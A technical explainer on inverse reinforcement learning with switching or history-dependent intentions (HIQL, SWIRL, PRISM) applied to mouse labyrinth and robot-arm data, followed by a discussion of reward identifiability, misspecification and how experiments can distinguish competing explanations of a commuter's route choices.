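In hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), Zhu and colleagues assume that intentions switch abruptly. At each step, one of K intentions is active, each with its own reward, and a table gives the probability of moving from each intention to each other one. If the "water" intention continues with probability 0.95, it lasts 20 steps on average. The chance of leaving it is 5% at every step, regardless of how recently the mouse drank.

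HIQL fits this model by EM. The E-step passes through each trajectory forwards and backwards, so it can use later steps to infer earlier intentions. For instance, if a mouse reaches the port ten steps after an ambiguous junction, it was probably already heading for water at the junction. The E-step considers every pair of successive intentions at each step, so the amount of computation is proportional to nK² for n steps and K intentions. With 500 steps and three intentions, that is about 4,500 pairs.

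The M-step updates the switching table and fits each reward, counting every step according to its probability of belonging to that intention. HIQL can do this with inverse action-value iteration. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1,

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = log π(a | s) − log π(b | s),

so the demonstrator's action frequencies give linear equations for the rewards in each state. The equations still leave one free number per state, as with any softmax policy. This procedure needs the transition model, but a slower variant learns from sampled transitions instead.

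HIQL predicted held-out runs better than dynamic IRL. Zhu and colleagues chose two intentions, "thirsty" and "tired", because two gave the best value of the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. They conclude that a step function describes changes of intention better than a smooth curve. But in their simulated test, HIQL did better than dynamic IRL even when each method had only one intention, so part of its advantage must come from how it fits rewards. The simulated demonstrator was also designed to switch intentions abruptly.

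Drift may suit some behaviours and switching others. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) present a framework that allows both in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*. Using it, they found that mice switched between a small set of objectives while catching crickets, and that other mice's rewards changed gradually as they learned a labyrinth. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) avoids discrete switches by combining reusable patterns of behaviour with weights that vary over time.

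### Switches that depend on place and recent history

A mouse is more likely to change its goal at the water port than in an empty corridor. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, therefore let the switching probabilities depend on the current state. Their method, SWIRL, also lets each reward depend on the last few states. Otherwise, a reward for being at the port would encourage the mouse to stay there, even though it gets no more water for 90 seconds. In the "explore" mode that SWIRL inferred, the reward was 0.7 for arriving at the port, 0.4 for staying and 1.0 for leaving.

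SWIRL uses the same forward and backward passes as HIQL, but handles history by enlarging the state. With a two-step history, a state includes both the current node and the previous one, such as "at node 5, having come from node 2". Each can be any of 127 nodes, which makes 127² = 16,129 combinations. A three-step history gives more than two million. Most of these combinations are impossible, since the maze has only 126 corridors and therefore 252 ordered pairs of neighbouring nodes. A program that leaves out the impossible combinations can handle longer histories, but the number of states still roughly doubles with each extra step. Ke and colleagues report 15 to 30 minutes for a two-step history and two to three hours for a four-step one, on powerful graphics processors.

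They cut the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each, without preselecting similar runs, and a single trajectory could include several trips to the port. SWIRL found "water", "home" and "explore" modes. The "water" segments usually ended at the port and the "home" segments near the entrance. Versions of SWIRL without both kinds of history produced many rapid switches that were hard to interpret.

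### Switches that depend on the whole history

A fixed window cannot represent thirst that builds up over hundreds of steps. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the switching table with a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal summary of the trajectory at every step. From this summary, the network computes a gate weight fₖ for each intention. Their method, PRISM, then combines the gate weights with the probability of the recorded action under each reward:

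probability of intention k = fₖ πₖ(a | s) / Σ fⱼ πⱼ(a | s), summing over intentions j.

For example, the gate weights might be 0.7 for "water" and 0.3 for "home" when the mouse makes a turn that has probability 0.2 under the "water" reward and 0.6 under the "home" reward. The products are 0.14 and 0.18. Dividing by their sum, 0.32, gives 0.44 and 0.56, so "home" is now slightly more likely. The M-step trains the network to produce weights closer to these values at that point in the trajectory, and refits both rewards, weighting the step by 0.44 for "water" and 0.56 for "home".

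Given the gate weights, PRISM treats the steps as independent, so its E-step needs only nK calculations, or 1,500 for 500 steps and three intentions. This saves little time in practice. On the labyrinth data, the E-step took 0.03 of the 1.92 seconds in each round, while fitting the three rewards took 1.80. The whole run took about five minutes. A drawback of the simpler E-step is that a later arrival at the port does not directly change the intention assigned to an earlier junction.

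### The frustration gridworld

Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated demonstrator whose switches between goals depend on accumulated experience. It starts by heading for the far corner of a 5-by-5 grid, and each barrier it runs into adds 1 to a hidden frustration counter c. It switches between heading for the corner and returning to the start with probability 0.15c, capped at 0.9, and each switch resets the counter to zero. HIQL's switching table cannot represent this counter.

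With 1,024 trajectories, PRISM predicted held-out behaviour best, and its estimated intentions followed the rise in frustration. The table shows the difference in value between the learned policies and the demonstrator's policy under the true rewards, so lower is better.

| Method | Rewards | Error for "goal" | Error for "abandon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2 | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL | 2 | 2.51 | 6.12 |
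| Inverse action-value iteration | 1 | 2.06 | 6.74 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | 1 | 5.32 | 6.67 |

PRISM only modestly outperformed HIQL, even though the test was designed around a kind of memory that HIQL lacks. A single reward recovered the "goal" behaviour best but did badly on "abandon".

### Prediction in the labyrinth

On the 238 mouse trajectories, PRISM with three intentions reached a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL with a two-step history. This means that PRISM typically assigned a probability of 52% to the move the mouse made, and SWIRL 48%. SWIRL might have come closer with a longer history, since Ke and colleagues got better predictions with three and four steps than with two.

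A more serious problem with the comparison is that PRISM's network receives the current action as well as the current state before it sets the gate weights. If one intention always produces a left turn and another always produces a right turn, a gate that has received the turn can select the matching intention. The model then gives every recorded turn a probability of 1 without predicting anything. If the held-out score uses these gate weights, as the definition of the model implies, it is not a pure test of prediction, and it gives PRISM an advantage that SWIRL does not have.

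The score also kept improving as Sheng and colleagues added intentions:

| Number of intentions | Labyrinth | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

They chose three intentions for the labyrinth because adding more brought smaller gains, the task has two obvious goals besides exploring, and SWIRL's main results also use three. They also penalised rapid changes in the gate weights, which partly explains why the segments are long and tidy.

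### Phases of a robot's movement

The robot-arm data come from BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people remotely controlling a robot arm to move objects. PRISM needs a finite set of states, so the researchers used an existing vision network to summarise each camera image and sorted the summaries into 2,048 groups. They sorted the arm's movements into 32 groups in the same way.

With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. Nobody had labelled these phases, and their boundaries were consistent across objects and settings. With five or more intentions, the predictions improved further but the segments became too short to name, so the researchers chose four.

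Different phases of a trajectory can share a single goal. An operator who only wants to put a cup on a shelf still has to approach the cup, grasp it and carry it. If the state records where the cup is and whether the gripper holds it, a single reward for having the cup on the shelf can explain all three phases.

### Do the mice have three goals?

The four methods give different answers for the same group of mice, partly because the analysts prepared the recordings differently.

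| Method | Recordings | Goals reported | Effect of adding another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | 200 similar short runs | water, home | the water map appears twice |
| HIQL | 200 short runs | thirsty, tired | worse information criterion |
| SWIRL | 238 trajectories of 500 steps | water, home, explore | "explore" splits into two similar maps |
| PRISM | 238 trajectories of 500 steps | water, home, explore | prediction still improves |

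The "water" and "home" maps have some support, because SWIRL assigned high rewards to the water port and the entrance without being given their locations. However, mice visit both places often, so many other descriptions of their behaviour would also identify them. Rosenberg and colleagues had already sorted the behaviour by hand into walking to the water, walking to the exit and exploring.

The case for an "explore" goal is weaker. Thirsty mice spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring, and Rosenberg and colleagues reproduced much of this behaviour without any reward map. Their simulated mouse used four turning habits, such as alternating left and right turns and continuing forwards rather than reversing. It covered the maze about 87% as efficiently as the real mice, compared with 60% for random turns. An "explore" reward fitted to such behaviour may describe these habits rather than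 places the mouse wants to reach.

A mouse might also have one unchanging reward that depends on an internal state such as thirst. Suppose water is worth 3 to a thirsty mouse and nothing to one that has drunk enough, while home is always worth 1. The mouse runs to the port, drinks and goes home. Thirst is unrecorded context here, so a learner would fit a "water" reward and a "home" reward with a switch at the port. Both accounts can fit the recordings equally well, but they make different predictions for mice that drink before entering the maze. The thirst account predicts that these mice would stop running to the port. The switching models' predictions would not change, because the models have no input for the earlier drink. Data from the second group of mice cannot distinguish the two accounts, because those mice were not thirsty and also had no water in the maze.

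All four switching methods calculate action values as if the current reward would last forever. A mouse with a single reward that includes thirst, by contrast, could plan for its future needs, for example by staying near the port until the next drop is available. A switching method would have to explain this waiting by adding reward to places near the port or by inferring another intention.

Some methods directly infer a single reward with memory. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) represents it as a reward machine, whose internal state changes as events occur and determines what is rewarded next. Memory can also be part of the policy instead of the reward. In one experiment, mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the correct side changed from time to time. Zhu and colleagues described the mice's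 choices with three intentions, "exploitation", "exploration" and "disengaged", although two intentions fitted the data about as well. But trying the other spout need not mean that a mouse's intention has changed, because a mouse that always wants water also has to do this when the first spout stops working. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* fits choices in a similar task with a small controller whose internal states keep track of past results.

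Comparing inferred rewards with measurements not used in the fitting tests them better than checking how well they predict behavior or how easily their maps can be named. Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to earlier recordings of mice in an empty arena that included measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The inferred reward correlated with dopamine at 0.48 and 0.40 in two of the five modes, but only at 0.04 to 0.27 in the other three. This is partial evidence that some of the inferred rewards correspond to something in the animal, although it does not show that the modes are separate goals.

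### Complete records and known dynamics

PRISM relaxes the assumption of a single objective, but it still needs the state and action at every step and a transition model that is either known or estimated beforehand. It also analyses only finished recordings, so it cannot track a demonstrator's intention in real time. SWIRL has a version that needs no transition model. In a simulated grid, the rewards this version inferred had a correlation of 0.74 with the true ones but were noisier than the standard version's.

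Ke and colleagues also tested SWIRL on simulated data with some states and actions randomly scrambled. It still gave reasonable results with 30% scrambled, which they take as a sign that it can tolerate incomplete data. Records from a camera that doesn't cover the water port are a harder case, because they lack the event that explains why the mouse turned round.

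## What can be inferred when several assumptions fail together

A gap in the record can look like a change of goal, and errors and false beliefs can leave the same traces. Suppose a driver can take a short or a long route to work. Her log, which shows only the route, has her taking the long one on 3 trips in 10. At least four explanations fit:

- *Random error.* She prefers the short route but chooses with β = 1, and its value is higher by log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85.
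- *Unseen roadworks.* Roadworks close the short route on 30% of days, and she always takes the best open route.
- *False belief.* It rains on 30% of days, and she wrongly believes that rain brings the short route to a standstill.
- *Second goal.* On 30% of days she wants the scenery along the long route, and on the others she wants to arrive early.

If the days with roadworks, rain or a wish for scenery fall at random, each trip has a 30% chance of being long under every explanation. Any log therefore has the same probability under all four, however many trips it contains. Once conditions change, the explanations predict different shares of long trips, as the table shows.

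| Explanation | Short route's advantage doubles | Roadworks end | Driver gets accurate traffic reports | Long route loses its scenery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 16% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Unseen roadworks | 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| False belief | 30% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Second goal | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0% |

Mixtures fit too. Roadworks on one day in ten, plus mistakes on 22% of the other days, also produce 30%.

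### Counting the unknowns

In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, completely describing behaviour takes three free probabilities per state, because the four sum to one. That makes 30 numbers, but there are 40 rewards to infer. Cao and colleagues use this count to explain why shaping leaves one free number per state even when the learner knows the transition model.

If it does not, there are also 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 unknown transition probabilities. The analyst can estimate these from recorded outcomes, but the demonstrator may have false beliefs about them, which adds another 360 unknowns unless the analyst assumes rational expectations. A second intention adds 40 more rewards, and a separate rationality parameter for each state adds 10. As long as each choice depends only on the current state, more trajectories make the estimates of the 30 numbers more precise but do not add new numbers.

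### Can simplicity separate preferences from irrationality?

A scientist with too many explanations usually prefers the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this does not work here. They describe a person as a pair, consisting of a reward and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. The learner knows the person's behaviour in every state and has to recover the pair. Their argument has six steps:

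1. Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner can be anything. A planner that ignores its reward and always produces the observed behaviour is enough.
2. The learner therefore needs another criterion, and the obvious one is to prefer the pair that the shortest computer program can describe.
3. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour.
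4. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour, so they are among the simplest that fit.
5. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite.
6. A pair that people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail.

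Three absurd pairs fit a driver who always chooses the short route. In the first, she wants nothing and takes that route regardless. In the second, she is perfectly rational and wants only to perform the actions she performs. In the third, she hates each of those actions and always does what she likes least.

The first five steps are sound for any programming language in which operations such as negation are short. The sixth is a conjecture, and much of the argument depends on it. Steps 3 and 4 show only that the absurd pairs are within a fixed length of the simplest one. If each extra bit of program halves a pair's prior probability, an absurd pair that is 20 bits longer than the reasonable one is about a million times less likely.

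Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture with evidence that human bias is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to reproduce such details. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and a person's judgements can change with the order of the questions.

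Observing the person in more environments does not help, since the absurd pairs can fit the person's behavior there too. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls such preferences "prediction-identical" and compares them to two physical theories that agree on every possible observation. A physicist can use either theory, but the choice matters for an assistant that acts on the driver's preferences, because it would take opposite routes for a reward and its reverse. If nothing is known about the planner, then for any policy the assistant follows, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

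### Replies that add assumptions or data

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that preferences can be known, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. People must therefore share assumptions beyond simplicity, and the Boltzmann rule is a crude example. Jarrett and colleagues accept that an analyst has to make some assumption in advance, but argue that it need not be perfect optimality, which would leave no room to describe a person's biases.

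Another reply is to learn the planner from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and reported serious practical difficulties. Tasks with known rewards make it easier, as in the experiments by Reddy and colleagues, but the learner must still assume that people plan in the same way on tasks where it doesn't know their rewards.

A learner could also look inside the decision process. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. Her hand loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, and she calls. She may want to win and think the odds favor her, or she may want Bob to win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Both explanations fit her call, though the rewards are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, its code might show which estimate she used, provided that a variable named "probability of winning" really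 represented that probability. For a human Alice, someone would first have to work out what her brain states represent.

### Small errors in the assumed model

Most learners assume a particular planner, so it matters what happens when that assumption is slightly wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove exactly which errors the standard models tolerate when the learner sees the demonstrator's whole policy.

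If the learner needs to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, and the maximum causal entropy model tolerates only a wrong value of the corresponding parameter. If the learner needs only the best policy, the Boltzmann model tolerates any demonstrator who tries every action and chooses the best ones most often. That covers most random errors, but not errors that most demonstrators make, such as missing the badly signed turn that 60% of drivers miss. The assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no errors.

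Errors in the discount factor or the transition model are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to a maximum of 1. However small the error in the discount factor or transition model, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one cannot be guaranteed to stay within any bound below 0.5.

The fork example shows why. Suppose drivers take the scenic road 73% of the time, and the learner assumes a discount factor of γ = 0.9. A reward of 1 for the scenic road and 0 for everything else fits this behaviour. So does the same reward with 18 added for taking the dull road and −2 for every step in its car park, because 18 − 0.9 × 2 / 0.1 = 0. But if the drivers' discount factor is actually 0.89, the later penalties add up to only 0.89 × 2 / 0.11 = 16.2. Under the second reward, the dull road is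 then worth 1.8 and the scenic road 1, so a planner with the correct discount factor would take the dull road. With a larger bonus and larger penalties, an even smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect.

Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. Softmax drivers choosing between two roads take one 50.25% of the time if it is better by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01. The proof relies on demonstrators who are almost indifferent, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that these may be rare.

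These are worst cases, and a learner can avoid some of them by restricting the rewards it considers. In the fork example, fixing the reward of both car parks at zero excludes the misleading solution. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile, although there is no general guarantee that a given level of accuracy is enough.

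### Two environments or two planning horizons

If the learner can rely on the softmax model, seeing the same reward at work in two settings removes most of the remaining ambiguity. With β = 1, the reward that explains a demonstrator's policy is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summing over next states s′,

where the demonstrator's values v(s) are unknown. A second demonstrator with the same reward but different dynamics gives another equation of this kind for each state and action. Setting the two expressions for r(s, a) equal gives, with 10 states and 4 actions, 40 linear equations in 20 unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that these equations determine the reward up to a constant if the two settings differ enough.

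Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a computable test of whether two demonstrators are enough to identify the reward up to a constant. With n states, the matrix of coefficients must have rank 2n − 1, which is 19 here. Full rank is impossible because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour. In a simulated grid of 100 states, two demonstrators passed the test when random moves replaced 20% of one's intended moves and 40% of the other's. One demonstrator can also be enough if the environment changes and the demonstrator adapts. But if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

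Demonstrators in the same environment can also reveal the reward if their planning horizons differ. Suppose people choose between a snack now, worth x, and a meal one step later, worth y, and all other rewards are zero. With discount factor γ, the log-odds of waiting are γy − x. If people with γ = 0.9 wait 69% of the time and people with γ = 0.5 wait 50% of the time, then 0.9y − x = 0.8 and 0.5y − x = 0. These equations give y = 2 and x = 1, which neither group's choices could have shown alone. In general, this works only if the actions differ enough in where they lead.

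The learner also has to know the discount factors. If the less patient group's discount factor were 0.7, the same choices would imply y = 4 and x = 2.8. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies the case where the discount factors are unknown. In a toy problem with only two experts, every pair of discount factors fitted the data with some reward, and about 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. With the full sets of experts in the test problems, only the true discount factors fitted the behaviour.

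### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can identify the reward whenever part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. A farmer cannot influence the weather, so an extra reward for sunny days never changes what she does, and her behavior cannot reveal whether she likes sunshine.

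A learner may not need to resolve every ambiguity in the reward to predict behaviour in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that the prediction is safe exactly when watching a demonstrator in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. A computer can check this condition from the transition models and discount factors alone, before anyone acts in the new environment.

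The researchers tested the condition on a grid where a random wind pushed the agent. Four demonstrators, each facing a different distribution of winds, were enough to predict behaviour under any other distribution, although the reward remained ambiguous. They also studied a standard economic model of a firm that invests while its productivity fluctuates. Identifying the reward required a matrix of rank 799, but the data from two firms gave a matrix of rank only 552. Even so, the data determined how a firm would behave with productivity shocks at least 15 times as large. When the researchers restricted the reward to a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the data identified the weights exactly.

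Predictions also remain valid when an analyst changes the reward by a known amount and keeps the dynamics the same, as with the subsidy for new bus engines. Every reward that fitted the old behaviour then predicts the same new behaviour, because adding the subsidy does not change the shaping terms.

Rawat and Rust describe a study of a larger policy question, car taxation in Denmark. The tax on new cars had varied too little for analysts to extrapolate from past changes, so Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated consumers' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could raise revenue, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and make most Danes better off.

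Showing that people would be better off takes more than predicting their behaviour correctly. Two explanations of the commuter's long trips predict the same choices if she keeps driving herself, but they have different implications for a car that always takes the short route. If the long trips are mistakes, her average reward is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.59, and the car would raise it to 0.85. If she has good private reasons for them, distributed as in the economists' model, the car would lower her average reward by log(1 + e^0.85) − 0.85 = 0.36.

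### What each method keeps fixed

Several methods relax more than one assumption at once. Each keeps the problem solvable by holding something else fixed, and that choice largely determines the explanation it would produce for the commuter's long trips.

| Method | What it allows for | What it keeps fixed | Likely explanation of the long trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRLEED | Differences in skill, individual biases | A mostly shared goal, known transitions | Imprecise choices |
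| SERD | Unknown rewards and transitions | Softmax choices, complete records | A small difference in value between the routes |
| Inverse rational control | False beliefs, limited senses, unknown rewards | Good planning, a known task structure | Changing beliefs about the roads |
| Benac and colleagues | Unrecorded context, unknown transitions | Near-optimal experts, a shared base reward | Missing information |
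| SWIRL without a transition model | Changing goals, memory, unknown transitions | Softmax choices, complete records | A second goal |
| Jarrett and colleagues | Biased beliefs, limited planning | A reward chosen by the analyst | Pessimism or inflexible habits |

Bogert's patrolling experiment, which combined hidden steps with unknown success rates, kept fixed what each movement was meant to do.

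The tests of these methods mostly used simulated demonstrators that satisfied the fixed assumption, so they do not show which method to trust with the commuter. That choice depends on outside knowledge. For example, Benac and colleagues say that an analyst who trusts the hospital's record-keeping should attribute unexplained treatments to error, while one who trusts the doctors should attribute them to missing information.

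An analyst who is unsure can fit several of these models and check whether they recommend the same action. A car that will take over the driving should always take the short route if the driver's choices came from random error or a false belief about rain, so there is no need to distinguish these two explanations. It should not always do so if the choices came from roadworks or a wish for scenery. How useful a log is therefore depends on its purpose, which is why Lazzati and Metelli judge data by the worst-case loss for the intended use.

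### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct test is to change one condition and see whether the commuter's choices change. If she takes the short route ten times in a row after the roadworks end, the roadworks explanation gains strong support, because such a run has a probability of only 0.7¹⁰, or 3%, under each of the other explanations. If her long trips drop from 30% to 20% over many weeks, roadworks probably caused about a third of them. The test for random error takes longer, because doubling the short route's advantage reduces the long trips only to 16%, and it would usually take about 50 trips to distinguish 16% from 30%.

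*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that a learner free to set the transition probabilities can use such experiments to recover the reward as fully as theory allows, and that the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. If the learner has to choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy. Like the commuter's tests, these experiments assume that people generally act on what they want. Without that assumption, no intervention could rule out the absurd pairs.

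Experiments may be impossible with patients or old records, but an analyst can often record more. Adding the dates of roadworks to the log would show whether the long trips coincide with them. If Benac and colleagues' method estimates that a lot of information is missing, that is a reason to collect such data. Weather data are harder to interpret. If all the long trips fall on rainy days, the driver may believe that rain causes jams, or she may dislike the short route in the rain. Travel times can show that rain does not slow the traffic, but not what she believes. Giving her accurate traffic reports would help distinguish the two explanations, because the reports should correct a false belief but not change a dislike.

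Asking her takes even less effort, though people's accounts of their own motives can be unreliable. Her answers about facts are easier to check. If she says that the short route takes an hour in the rain and the recorded times show 20 minutes, she has a false belief, whatever she wants from the drive.
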